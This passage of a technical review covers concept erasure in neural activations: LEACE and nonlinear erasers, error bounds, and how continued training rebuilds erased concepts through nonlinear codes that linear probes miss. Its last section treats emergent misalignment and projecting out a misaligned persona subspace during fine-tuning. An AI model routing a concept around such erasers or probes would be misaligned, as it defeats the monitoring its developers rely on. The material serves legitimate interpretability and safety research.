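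Most of that leakage was nonlinear, since a linear reader given the diagnosis reached an AUROC of only 0.606. Part of the linear leakage came from estimation error. In a follow-up, the researchers fitted the eraser on the same activations they were releasing, so that overall guardedness held exactly. The linear reader's AUROC then fell to 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. The evidence from this dataset covers only one pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax.

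Erasure also hid task information from linear probes more than it removed it. The AUROC of a linear probe for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while that of a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that removes the differences within each task label instead of the overall difference. With this version, the linear probe reached 0.865, and conditional leakage was about the same as before, at 0.767. However, this version no longer guards the concept over the whole dataset, and nonlinear probes can still find it.

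A second test used 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four image models. After LEACE, linear readers had an AUROC of only 0.538–0.554 on new images, but small neural networks reached 0.863–0.903. The networks did almost as well among images with the same task label (0.860–0.900), so most of this leakage was nonlinear and had little to do with the task label. In most pairs, the two attributes were only weakly associated. For CLIP, one of the four models, a linear reader given the task label reached 0.579 on average and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest association, as the proposition predicts.

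### Error from finite samples

Researchers fit an eraser to sample averages, which differ by chance from the true ones. A sample of 100 points from the four clusters might contain 30 at (1, 1), 20 at (−1, −1) and 25 at each of the others. The sample averages of the two classes then differ by (0.2, 0.2), so LEACE removes the diagonal direction, even though the true averages are equal and there is no linear information to erase. This merges the two positive clusters into one point between the negative ones, and a nonlinear probe can still recover Z.

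When the true averages differ, estimation error also causes linear leakage. The estimated difference points in a slightly wrong direction, so removing it leaves part of the true difference behind. He and colleagues estimate that in whitened coordinates the squared length of this remainder is about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)), where *d* is the number of dimensions, *n* is the number of examples used to fit the eraser and *p* is the share of those examples with the concept. The estimate assumes that the concept is strong compared with the estimation error, but does not otherwise depend on its strength.

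If each class has a normal distribution, a linear reader aligned with the remainder would have an AUROC of Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p)))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,024 dimensions (d) and 8,000 examples (n), half of them with the concept (p = 0.5), this is 0.69. Reducing it to 0.51 would take more than 3 million examples, and activations with more dimensions would need proportionally more.

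*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) measured the effect in a simulation, also with 1,024 dimensions, where removing one known direction was enough to guard the concept. The table gives the AUROC of separately trained probes after erasure by orthogonal projection.

| Examples used to fit the eraser | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
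| AUROC after erasure | 0.881 | 0.754 | 0.683 | 0.622 | 0.572 |

An eraser built from the true direction left an AUROC of 0.499 at every sample size, so estimation error explains all of the leakage in the table. The probes did worse than the formula's upper estimate, as expected, because a probe must learn the leftover direction from limited data. A version of LEACE with a more stable covariance estimate was also tested on two real datasets. On the first, the AUROC after erasure fell from 0.876 when the eraser was fitted on 100 examples to 0.647 with 6,000. On the second, it fell from 0.927 with 100 examples to 0.626 with 4,000.

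A sound test also needs a newly fitted probe, because an edit can make the original probe fail without removing the information it used. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examined a soft filter that shrinks a concept's directions without deleting them. Across three language models and seven concepts, newly fitted probes had an AUROC of 0.928 both with and without the filter. The filter is invertible, so a new probe can compensate with larger weights along the shrunken directions.

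These leaks complicate any study of whether training brings back an erased concept. If a new probe has an AUROC of 0.57 after training, the training may have restored some of the concept, or the eraser may have left that much behind from the start. To tell the two apart, researchers need to fit a probe to the erased activations before training resumes and test it on data not used to fit either the eraser or the probe.

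## Erasure against nonlinear readers

To stop every reader, an eraser must make the erased activations, X′, statistically independent of the concept Z, meaning that X′ has the same distribution for every value of Z. Linear guardedness requires only equal averages. Researchers have tried to go further by equalising the averages of selected nonlinear features, then covariances, and finally the whole distribution. The newest methods come close to independence on fixed activations, but sensitive tests can still detect Z in X′.

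### Kernelized erasure

A linear eraser can block some nonlinear readers if it works on nonlinear features of the activation. For an activation x with two numbers, the feature list Φ(x) could be 1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂² and √2x₁x₂. A linear reader of these features is a quadratic reader of the activation. The inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(y) equals (x·y + 1)², so an algorithm that needs only inner products can work with the features without listing them. Such a function is called a kernel, and some kernels correspond to infinitely many features.

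*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) used kernels to extend R-LACE, the game between a linear predictor and a projection. Both operate on the kernel's features, which are nonlinear functions of the activation, and the projection removes one direction from the feature space. Later layers need an activation rather than a list of features, so the researchers trained a small neural network to produce activations whose features were as close as possible to the projected ones. An exact match may not exist. In the four-cluster example, where Z is the sign of x₁x₂, the projection sets that product to 0 and leaves x₁² and x₂² at 1. No activation has those features, because the product must be 1 or −1 when both squares are 1.

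The researchers tested the method on gender in word vectors. Before erasure, every kernel reader predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. After erasure, readers with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian and 75% for Laplace, where guessing gives about 50%. But a polynomial reader with different settings still reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. Combining several kernels in one eraser did not help.

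*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that linearly erasing a concept from a kernel's features stops linear readers of those features from finding it, but a nonlinear reader can still do so. This approach would guarantee that the features are independent of the concept only if the features had an approximately normal distribution.

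### Equal means and covariances

In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) derived QLEACE, a quadratic version of LEACE that gives every class the same mean and covariance matrix. Because the average of a quadratic function depends only on the mean and covariance of its input, the LEACE proof carries over, and no quadratic reader can beat a constant guess on any convex loss.

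To find the smallest edit, QLEACE uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. If the activation is a single number, the map for class *i*, with mean mᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, is

Tᵢ(x) = m̄ + (σ̄/σᵢ)(x − mᵢ),

where m̄ and σ̄ are the averages of the class means and standard deviations, weighted by class size. With more dimensions, the matrix Σᵢ^(−1/2)(Σᵢ^(1/2) Σ̄ Σᵢ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σᵢ^(−1/2) replaces the ratio σ̄/σᵢ. Here Σᵢ is the covariance of class *i* and Σ̄ is the common target covariance, which an iterative algorithm computes.

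QLEACE applies a different map to each class, so it needs the label of every input it edits, and the edit can add information about that label. Suppose half the inputs have the concept, and their activations are 1 or −1 equally often, while the other inputs have activations of 0 in 75% of cases and 1 or −1 in 12.5% each. Both classes have a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 with the concept and 0.5 without it. QLEACE makes both standard deviations 0.75 by multiplying activations with the concept by 0.75 and those without it by 1.5. Before the edit, the best possible reader was right 87.5% of the time, because both classes contained 1 and −1. After it, inputs with the concept are at ±0.75 and the others are at 0 or ±1.5, so a nonlinear reader can always be right.

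Quirke and Belrose ran into this problem when they trained image classifiers on edited images. Here, X is the image and Z is its class. Earlier work had suggested that networks learn from means and covariances before more complicated statistics, so Quirke and Belrose wanted to know how well networks would learn without the simpler ones. They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which plots the loss on validation images against the size of the training set. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Higher numbers mean learning was harder.

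| Network | Unedited images | LEACE | QLEACE | Label-free variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 8.94 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 6.83 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 4.92 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 8.67 |

Editing images with QLEACE made learning much harder for the two simpler networks but far easier for ConvNeXt. Quirke and Belrose call the second effect backfiring. In ConvNeXt and Swin, the loss stayed high early in training, fell sharply after about 16 epochs and ended lower than on unedited images. Swin's slow start obscures its lower final loss in the table. Backfiring also occurred in less advanced networks, in every two- and three-layer perceptron trained on another dataset, CIFARNet. The likely cause is that pixel values have a fixed range, so all possible images fill a cube, and QLEACE stretches that cube into a different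 shape for each class.

The label-free variant, ALF-QLEACE, applies LEACE and then uses the same projection on every image to remove the directions in which the class covariances differ most. Its output depends only on the image, so it cannot contain more information about the class than the image did. This rules out the kind of leak in the example above but leaves some quadratic information in place. ALF-QLEACE can still make learning easier. ConvNeXt did slightly better with it than on unedited images, perhaps because removing high-variance directions works like data augmentation (altering training images to help a network learn). Quirke and Belrose advise caution with quadratic erasers and consider LEACE the more reliable way to slow learning.

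### Matching whole distributions

Equalising a few statistics always leaves others, so later methods compare entire distributions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced LEOPARD, which searches for an orthogonal projection after which the classes look the same. It measures the difference between two classes by the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²):

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

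Here *a* and *a′* are projected activations drawn from one class, *b* and *b′* come from the other, and *k* is a kernel that gives nearby points a high similarity. If activations resemble their own class more than the other, the result is positive. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so no reader could distinguish the classes using a projection with an MMD of exactly zero. However, LEOPARD minimises an estimate computed from batches of data, which does not guarantee that the true value is zero.

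The method also assumes that all information about Z lies in a linear subspace that the projection can remove. This works for the four clusters, since x₁ alone has the same distribution for both values of Z, but the projection must discard x₂ entirely. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that LEOPARD struggled with strong linear signals, so their better version applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first.

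One test of this version of LEOPARD used BERT vectors of short biographies, with gender as the concept to erase. Before erasure, nonlinear probes predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.0%. When LEOPARD kept 150 of the 768 dimensions, gender accuracy fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the majority gender, and profession accuracy fell to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, both accuracies were 54.1%. In a test on tweets, where the concept was race as inferred from dialect, probes still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy after LEOPARD, compared with 50% for guessing. Two earlier methods that use neural networks as erasers, FaRM and KRaM, lowered race accuracy to 53.7% and preserved more information about sentiment.

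Such results depend on the probe. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's test on the biographies, KRaM left gender accuracy 2.9 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues also tested KRaM on BERT vectors of biographies and took the highest accuracy from several nonlinear probes. By that measure, KRaM and every other earlier method left accuracy at least about 8 points above chance. The two teams trained the erasers separately, so the choice of probes may not explain the whole difference.

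Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of neural networks to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC sums the squared covariances between kernel features of the erased activation and features of the concept, and with a suitable kernel it is zero only if the two are independent. Unlike kernelized erasure, which edits one fixed set of features, Obliviator changes the activation itself until no reader in the kernel's family can recover the concept. It brought the strongest probe close to chance on every dataset tested.

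Obliviator destroyed different amounts of other information depending on which model's activations it edited. Profession accuracy fell considerably with BERT, but only mildly with DeepSeek, a larger and more capable language model, when training also used profession labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss partly reflects how entangled gender and profession are in a model's activations, rather than a necessary link between the two.

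### How much perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information, in bits, any eraser must lose. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X, which is two bits if X has four equally likely values. H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and the mutual information I(X; X′) is the number of bits that X′ reveals about X. If an eraser makes X′ independent of Z, then I(X; X′) can be at most H(X|Z).

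The proof starts from an identity that holds for any three variables:

I(X; X′) = I(X′; Z) + I(X; X′ | Z) − I(X′; Z | X).

I(X′; Z) is zero because X′ and Z are independent. The last term is also zero because the eraser's only input is X, so X′ adds no information about Z once X is known. This leaves I(X; X′ | Z), which cannot exceed H(X|Z).

Suppose X has four equally likely values, and only 1 and 2 have the concept. An eraser can send 1 and 3 to the output *a*, and 2 and 4 to *b*. Both outputs are equally likely with and without the concept, so the output X′ is independent of the concept label Z. X′ keeps one of the two bits in X. This is the most that any output independent of Z can keep, because X still has two equally likely values once Z is known.

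Now suppose that only 1 has the concept. A deterministic eraser must send 1 to a single output, *a*. For the output to be independent of the concept, all the other inputs must also produce *a*, so the eraser keeps no information. A randomised eraser can send 2, 3 and 4 to *a*, *b* and *c*, and send 1 to one of these three outputs uniformly at random. Each output then has a probability of one third whether or not the input has the concept. This eraser keeps ¾ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits, which equals H(X|Z). *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* states that no eraser can reach this limit when the groups have distributions of different shapes, as they do here, but its argument covers only deterministic maps within each group.

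A randomised eraser can always reach the limit if X has finitely many values and each value occurs with only one value of Z. For biographies, the eraser could output a pair of activations, one from a man's biography and one from a woman's. One would be the real activation and the other a random draw from the opposite group. The pair has the same distribution for men and women, and anyone who knows the person's gender can pick out the real activation, so the output keeps H(X|Z) bits. But the limit doesn't measure how useful those bits are, and a profession classifier would have no way to determine which half of the pair to use.

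For a concept with two values, H(X|Z) is at most one bit below H(X), so the limit does not account for the large drops in profession accuracy under LEOPARD. Some of that loss is unavoidable because a classifier that reads fully erased activations must predict "nurse" equally often for men and women, so it makes mistakes if nurses are more common in one group. The rest occurs because LEOPARD can only discard whole directions.

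### An autoencoder that receives the concept separately

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) targets the limit directly. It trains an encoder that turns each activation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder that reconstructs the activation from the code and the label Z. Since the decoder receives Z separately, the code does not need to contain it. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a weight times the HSIC between the code and Z. Training requires labels, but the encoder can then erase the concept from new activations without them.

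The theorem guarantees that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of Z, the code keeps exactly H(X|Z) bits and so loses nothing except the concept. This follows from the identity above, because perfect reconstruction means that the code and Z together determine X. But the theorem assumes independence and does not prove that training achieves it.

The theory also assumes that each activation combines the concept with a separate factor U, that U is independent of the concept, and that no two combinations give the same activation. The biographies break the independence assumption, since profession belongs to U and is associated with gender. Simai and colleagues tested how much this matters by gradually increasing the dependence between the concept and one of three coordinates of U in a simulation. The probe stayed at chance throughout. The code lost more and more of the dependent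 coordinate but kept the other two almost perfectly.

On BERT vectors of biographies, the autoencoder reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, compared with 53.7% for guessing, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when it used profession labels. These figures come from the best of five training runs for each method. Erasure was less complete on LLaMA activations, where gender accuracy remained at about 63% and profession accuracy was about 81%.

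Simai and colleagues also tested independence directly on held-out tweets. They computed HSIC between the codes and the true race labels, then compared it with its values after shuffling the labels. If the codes were independent of race, the test would reject independence in about 1 of 20 samples. It rejected independence in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets and in 4 of 20 samples of 2,000. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it rejected independence in 13 of 20 samples on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. So the codes still depended on race, although much less than the original activations, for which 1,000 tweets were enough to reject independence every time.

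Using the method inside a running language model is harder, because later computation needs an ordinary activation instead of a 512-number code. One solution is to decode every code with the same value of Z. Simai and colleagues tried this just before the output step of Qwen2.5-7B, with toxicity as the concept and every state decoded as non-toxic. The resulting text was unusable. Its perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the original model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807, mainly because small reconstruction errors built up from token to token. Newly trained probes still predicted the original toxicity label with 77.1% accuracy, down from 86.8% before the edit. The topic of the text alone was enough to predict the label with 71.4% accuracy, so removing much more would also have removed information about the topic.

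### What full independence would give

If an eraser achieved independence, anything that later layers computed from X′ alone would also be independent of Z. Those layers would receive the same distribution of inputs for every value of the concept, so they would produce the same distribution of outputs. A developer could replace the later layers or train them for as long as they liked without recovering Z, which linear guardedness does not guarantee.

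However, the later layers must have no other source of information about Z. In a transformer, these layers combine activations from many tokens. If one token carried x₁ from the four-cluster example and another carried x₂, each would be independent of Z, but a layer that multiplied them could recover Z exactly. The eraser must therefore make all the activations that reach later layers jointly independent of Z. Any activation that bypasses the eraser can also reintroduce the concept.

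Independence also holds only for the distribution on which the eraser achieved it. Suppose that half the inputs have the concept, and that the eraser sends 1 and 3 to *a*, and 2 and 4 to *b*. If training changes the layers before the eraser so that 90% of inputs with the concept produce 1 and only 10% of those without it produce 3, *a* becomes nine times as common with the concept as without it. A reader that guesses whether the concept is present from the output alone is then right 90% of the time, even though the eraser has not changed.

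## How continued training brings an erased concept back

When an eraser stays in place during training and using a concept Z helps with the task, gradient descent tends to get information about Z past the eraser. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire worked out how this happens, using equations for a small linear network and experiments on toy networks and image classifiers.

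### The gradient under a fixed eraser

The simplest network that can respond to an eraser has two layers. An encoder, the matrix W, turns an input u into an activation X = Wu. The eraser is a fixed orthogonal projection P, which turns X into X′ = PX. An output head, the vector w, gives the prediction ŷ = w·X′. The input contains both Z and core features, meaning features the developer is happy for the model to use.

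Write e = ŷ − y for the error on one input, where y is the target, and let the loss be half the average squared error. If W changes by a small matrix D, the prediction changes by (Pw)·(Du), so the loss changes by about E[e (Pw)·(Du)]. The same reasoning applies to w. One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore changes the weights by

ΔW = −η (Pw) E[e u]ᵀ and Δw = −η PW E[e u].

The same formulas hold for cross-entropy if e is the predicted probability minus the label.

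Both updates have P as their leftmost factor, so they have no component in the directions that P removes. The encoder's old encoding of Z in those directions therefore doesn't change. But the column of W that multiplies Z changes by −η (Pw) E[eZ], so a new encoding of Z grows along Pw, the part of the head that survives the projection. The head already uses that direction for the core features.

How fast the concept returns depends on E[eZ], the covariance between the error e and the concept Z. In a fully trained linear model this covariance is zero, because otherwise the loss could be lowered further. Erasure makes it nonzero by removing Z's contribution from the predictions. Suppose Z has variance one and is independent of the core features, and the best linear predictor gives it a coefficient of β. Just after an exact erasure, E[eZ] is −β, and the first training step gives Z a coefficient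 of ηβ‖Pw‖² in the prediction.

Z starts to return at the first training step even after a perfect erasure, because this expression does not depend on how much of Z leaks through the eraser. If the new encoding grew in proportion to that leakage, an exact eraser would work forever.

### A worked example

Suppose the input is two independent numbers, c and Z, each with mean zero and variance one, and the target is c + Z. The encoder is the identity, so X = (c, Z), and the head is (1, 1), so the model predicts perfectly. The eraser then drops the second coordinate. The prediction becomes c, the error is −Z, and the loss is 0.5.

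At the first step, E[e u] = (0, −1) and Pw = (1, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the update raises the weight on Z in the first coordinate from 0 to 0.1 and leaves the other weights unchanged. The table shows how training continues.

| | Surviving coordinate | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after erasure | c | c | 0.5 |
| After one step | c + 0.1Z | c + 0.1Z | 0.405 |
| After two steps | c + 0.19Z | 1.009c + 0.192Z | 0.327 |
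| At the end (small steps) | 0.84(c + Z) | c + Z | 0 |

The model ends up predicting perfectly even though the eraser never changed. A new linear probe on the surviving coordinate can now predict Z better than a constant guess, so linear guardedness has failed.

Erasing Z a second time also does more damage, because it destroys c as well. The surviving coordinate is a single number that mixes c and Z equally, and the only linear eraser that removes Z from it sets it to zero.

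A developer could instead discard the old eraser and fit a new one to the whole activation, whose second coordinate still holds Z. An orthogonal projection along the covariance between X and Z would leave c in the activation, but in a direction that the head reads poorly. The prediction would drop to 0.17c and the loss would rise to 0.84, higher than after the first erasure. LEACE does better in this example because it uses the second coordinate to subtract Z from the first, which leaves 0.84c, and the head again predicts c.

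Removing the eraser altogether makes the model predict c + 2Z, because the old encoding of Z is intact and the new one adds to it. The model then relies on Z twice as much as it did before erasure.

Stopping training early can preserve part of the benefit of erasure, but mainly when Z correlates with the core features. The model can then partly compensate for losing Z by relying more on those features, and it does much of this quickly, before it has fully rebuilt Z. Fel and colleagues solved a simplified version of the equations for this case. With a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the best moment recovers about 98% of the performance lost to erasure, while the model relies on Z only 53% as much as it did before erasure. If Z were unrelated to the core features, recovering as much performance would bring reliance on Z back to 86% of its original level. Training to convergence fully restores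 that reliance in both cases.

### Residual networks

Most current models are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a running sum. Suppose the eraser acts on the sum after one block, and let F be the function computed by the later layers. By the chain rule, each earlier block receives a gradient that contains the error times P∇F, where ∇F is the direction in which a change to the sum would most increase the output. The additions pass this term back unchanged. Training therefore pushes every block before the eraser to write Z into directions that the later layers already use.

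A residual network also has more ways around the eraser than the two-layer model:

- Only the output matrix of the last block before the eraser keeps its old component in the erased directions. Earlier blocks can go on writing Z there, and blocks between them and the eraser can copy it into other directions.
- Blocks after the eraser also add to the sum, so they can put Z back into the erased direction. Keeping that direction empty would take a projection after every later block.
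- In a transformer, attention can bring in information about Z from other tokens.

### Refitting the eraser

A fixed eraser leaves a linear encoding that is easy to find, so the natural response is to refit the eraser periodically. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with one ReLU block before the eraser and one after it. Each input had six core features and Z, all independent and normally distributed, and the task was to predict a yes-or-no label that depended on all seven. They first trained the network without an eraser, then projected out the direction in which the activation covaried with Z and refitted that projection every K steps during 6,000 more steps of training.

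They measured how well probes could predict Z from the erased activations, using R², the share of the variance in Z that a probe's predictions explain. They also fitted a fresh eraser, applied it and measured the network's accuracy on the task. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with Z and 0.652 without it, so if the network depends on a linear encoding of Z, the fresh eraser should bring its accuracy down to 0.652 or lower.

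In a single run for each value of K, the outcome depended on how often they refitted:

- With refits every 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between refits. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.90 to 0.93, and a fresh eraser brought accuracy down to about 0.50, the level of guessing. This is lower than 0.652 because the new encoding overlapped with the core features, as in the worked example.
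- With refits every 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe found almost nothing, with an R² of at most 0.014. A small neural network still predicted Z with an R² of 0.99. A fresh eraser left accuracy at 0.80, so the network was using Z almost as well as possible through a code that linear erasure did not touch.

The refit interval that separates these outcomes is not fixed. Refitting every 20 steps left a linear encoding in the first experiment, but in a second experiment, with five random seeds and a different draw of the task, it led to the nonlinear code in every run. For the first 500 steps, the network rebuilt Z linearly within each interval, and a linear probe had an average R² of 0.89 to 0.98 just before each refit. The nonlinear code then took over. By step 600 to 800, a fresh eraser barely affected accuracy, and late in training the linear probe's R² had fallen to between 0.12 and 0.27.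 In both experiments, a linear encoding grows quickly but each refit removes it, while the nonlinear code survives every refit and keeps growing.

A linear probe alone is misleading here because it scores worst on the networks that use Z most successfully. Task accuracy just after a fresh erasure is more informative, but only if researchers know how well a model could do without Z. They can calculate this for a toy task but would have to estimate it for most language-model tasks.

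### The product code

The nonlinear code comes from a property of ReLU units. Suppose a unit receives *a* from the core features and *b* from Z, and outputs ReLU(*a* + *b*). The table shows four equally likely cases. The fourth column gives the part of the output that changes sign when *b* does, which is half the difference between the outputs for *b* and −*b*.

| *a* | *b* | ReLU(*a* + *b*) | Part that changes sign with *b* | Remainder after subtracting *b*/2 |
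|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The unit passes *b* on in full when *a* is 2 and blocks it when *a* is −2. On average half of *b* gets through, and this half is the linear part that an eraser removes. The remainder is *b*/2 when *a* is positive and −*b*/2 when *a* is negative. This remainder averages to zero for each value of *b*, so no linear probe can use it. But a later layer that also receives *a* can undo the change of sign and recover *b*, much as four ReLU units recovered Z from the four clusters.

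For any values of *a* and *b*, the remainder is half of

m(a, b) = ½(|a + b| − |a − b|) = ab / max(|a|, |b|).

The value m has the sign of the product *ab* and the absolute value of whichever number is closer to zero. If *a* and *b* are independent and each has a symmetric distribution, m is uncorrelated with both. A layer contains many such units with different weights, and their sum is a smoother version of this formula. In the trained networks, Z times a weighted sum of the core features, divided by the length of the input vector, accounted for 92–94% of the variance of the code.

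This code exists before training, and refitting strengthens it. Even in an untrained network with Z linearly erased, a small neural network predicted Z with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95. A nonlinear probe's success on erased activations is therefore not evidence that training has got around the eraser. In the five-seed experiment, training under repeated refits raised the code's size from 8–9% of the activation's size to 27–29%, and the block after the eraser learned to decode it.

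Only a nonlinear layer after the eraser can make the code useful. Just after an exact erasure, if the model fits the core features perfectly, the average error for a given input is −βZ. The code is uncorrelated with Z, so any weighted sum of its coordinates is also uncorrelated with the error, and adding such a sum to the prediction can't lower the squared loss. The need for a decoder also explains why the code grows slowly at first, when the code is weak and no later layer decodes it well. At that stage, improving either the code or the decoder alone does little good.

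To check this, Fel and colleagues removed the block after the eraser, leaving only a linear head, and again refitted the eraser every 20 steps. After about 600 steps, the network's accuracy had fallen to chance. The network kept rebuilding Z in directions that the head used for the core features, and each refit removed some of those features along with Z. In another run with refits every 10 steps, the nonlinear probe could still recover the information, with an R² of 0.93, but the network could not use it and its accuracy was 0.50.

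Unless the eraser is right at the end of a language model, many nonlinear layers follow it, and they could decode such a code. The toy network had one concept, seven inputs and a very simple task, so it doesn't show whether training would find such a code in a language model.

### Birds and backgrounds

Waterbirds is a standard image dataset for studying shortcuts. Each image shows a bird pasted onto a background, and the task is to classify the bird as a landbird or a waterbird. Fel and colleagues built a version with 2,066 training birds, in which every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land, so the background (Z here) predicted the answer perfectly in training. The test images showed each of 256 birds on both backgrounds, so a classifier that relied on the background would often be wrong. The measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination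 of bird type and background the classifier handles worst.

The main classifier used DINOv2, an image model that had already learned general visual features. Ordinary training of the whole network gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for the background from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They compared erasers with penalties that discourage the classifier from relying on that direction. The gradient penalty, for example, takes the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along the direction, and adds the square of that rate to the loss. A penalty does not remove Z, but like a fixed projection, a penalty on one fixed direction still lets the classifier use other directions.

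When training penalized the background's original difference-of-means direction, the current direction moved away from it, whereas without a penalty it barely moved. The fixed penalty still helped, since worst-group accuracy rose, but recomputing the direction often enough worked better. In one set of runs that updated the direction every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With updates every 5,000 steps, the classifier's reliance on the background grew back between updates.

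Experiments with LEACE support the prediction that a rebuilt concept overlaps with the features the task needs. The eraser was refitted at every step, and the activations just before it were examined. In ResNet-50, an older image model, the cosine similarity between the background direction and the direction separating the two kinds of bird rose from 0.14 to 0.44. In DINOv2 it rose from 0.04 to 0.39. Cosine similarity is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, so the rise means that erasing the background also removed more of the information that separates the birds.

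The clearest sign that the network had encoded the background nonlinearly came from applying LEACE at block 9, partway through DINOv2, while the whole network continued to train. The table gives the AUROC of three probes that predict the background from the erased activations.

| Probe | AUROC at block 9 |
|---|---|
| Original linear probe | 0.44 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.59 |
| Refitted nonlinear probe | above 0.98 |

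The linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. LEACE had made the average activations for land and water equal, but the two groups still varied in different directions, and the next layers turned that difference into a linear one. This resembles the product code, but it does not show that the network used the same formula. It is also weaker evidence than the toy experiments that training brought the concept back, because linear erasure often leaves nonlinear information even in a model that never changes.

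When the eraser was at the last layer instead, both the linear and nonlinear probes failed. Fel and colleagues attribute the lack of a code for the concept there to the linear readout after that layer. But in their main experiments, fully trained encoders had a three-layer nonlinear readout that could in principle have decoded such a code, so the lack of a decoder may not fully explain the result.

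Training can also remove much of the concept. One of the penalties multiplies the gradient by the activation's component along the concept direction, so the encoder can lower the penalty by shrinking that component. When DINOv2 was trained with this penalty and the direction was refreshed regularly, the activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird. The AUROC of newly fitted probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84. Linear and nonlinear probes differed by at most 0.02, which suggests that training had destroyed information rather than hidden it in a nonlinear form. In ResNet-50, the background remained linearly readable under the same penalty.

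### When removing a concept during training works

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions as well, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the directions of unwanted concepts from the activations during fine-tuning to prevent such side effects. They reported that it made misaligned answers about ten times rarer. This result seems to conflict with the equations above, in which the model quickly learns to use the concept again.

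*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a similar experiment. The researchers had identified a set of directions in the activations that carried the misaligned behavior. Throughout fine-tuning, they projected these directions out of every token's activation at several layers, which also blocked gradients along those directions. They removed the projection before testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned without those directions rather than the effect of the projection itself.

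While the projection is in place, weights that read only from the erased directions get no gradient from the task, so they keep their initial values. Those values take effect again once the projection is removed. The toy network already relied on Z before erasure, so removing the eraser gave c + 2Z. A language model that behaves well before fine-tuning starts without such a reliance, so freezing its weights in those directions preserves the good behavior.

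The fine-tuning task may also offer another way to lower the loss. Suppose that a third input, s, always equals Z in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, Z could be a general tendency to give harmful advice, and s a habit of giving bad advice about medicine only. The activation is (c, Z, s), the target is c + Z, and the head starts at (1, 0, 0), so the model encodes Z without using it. If only the head trains, the results are as follows:

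| Training | Final prediction | Prediction where s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No eraser | c + Z/2 + s/2 | c + Z/2 |
| Z erased during training, restored afterwards | c + s | c |

Both models fit the training data perfectly. Without an eraser, the model learns to rely partly on Z and partly on s, so some of the general tendency appears on unrelated questions. With the eraser, it relies only on s. In Waterbirds, the bird itself could serve as s, since it predicts the answer as well as the background does. In the two-layer example, nothing can replace Z, so the model can recover the lost performance only by rebuilding Z.

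The model can still rebuild Z even when s offers an alternative. If the encoder trains too, the gradient still pushes Z into the surviving coordinates, because Z and s have the same covariance with the error in the training data. The result then depends on whether the model rebuilds Z or learns to use s faster. In the toy network, Z is a raw input, so changing one weight is enough to write it in a new direction. A language model computes something like a misaligned persona over many layers, so rebuilding it elsewhere may take much longer than learning a narrow habit. If so, ablation could work for the length of a fine-tuning run even if much longer training would eventually bring the concept back.

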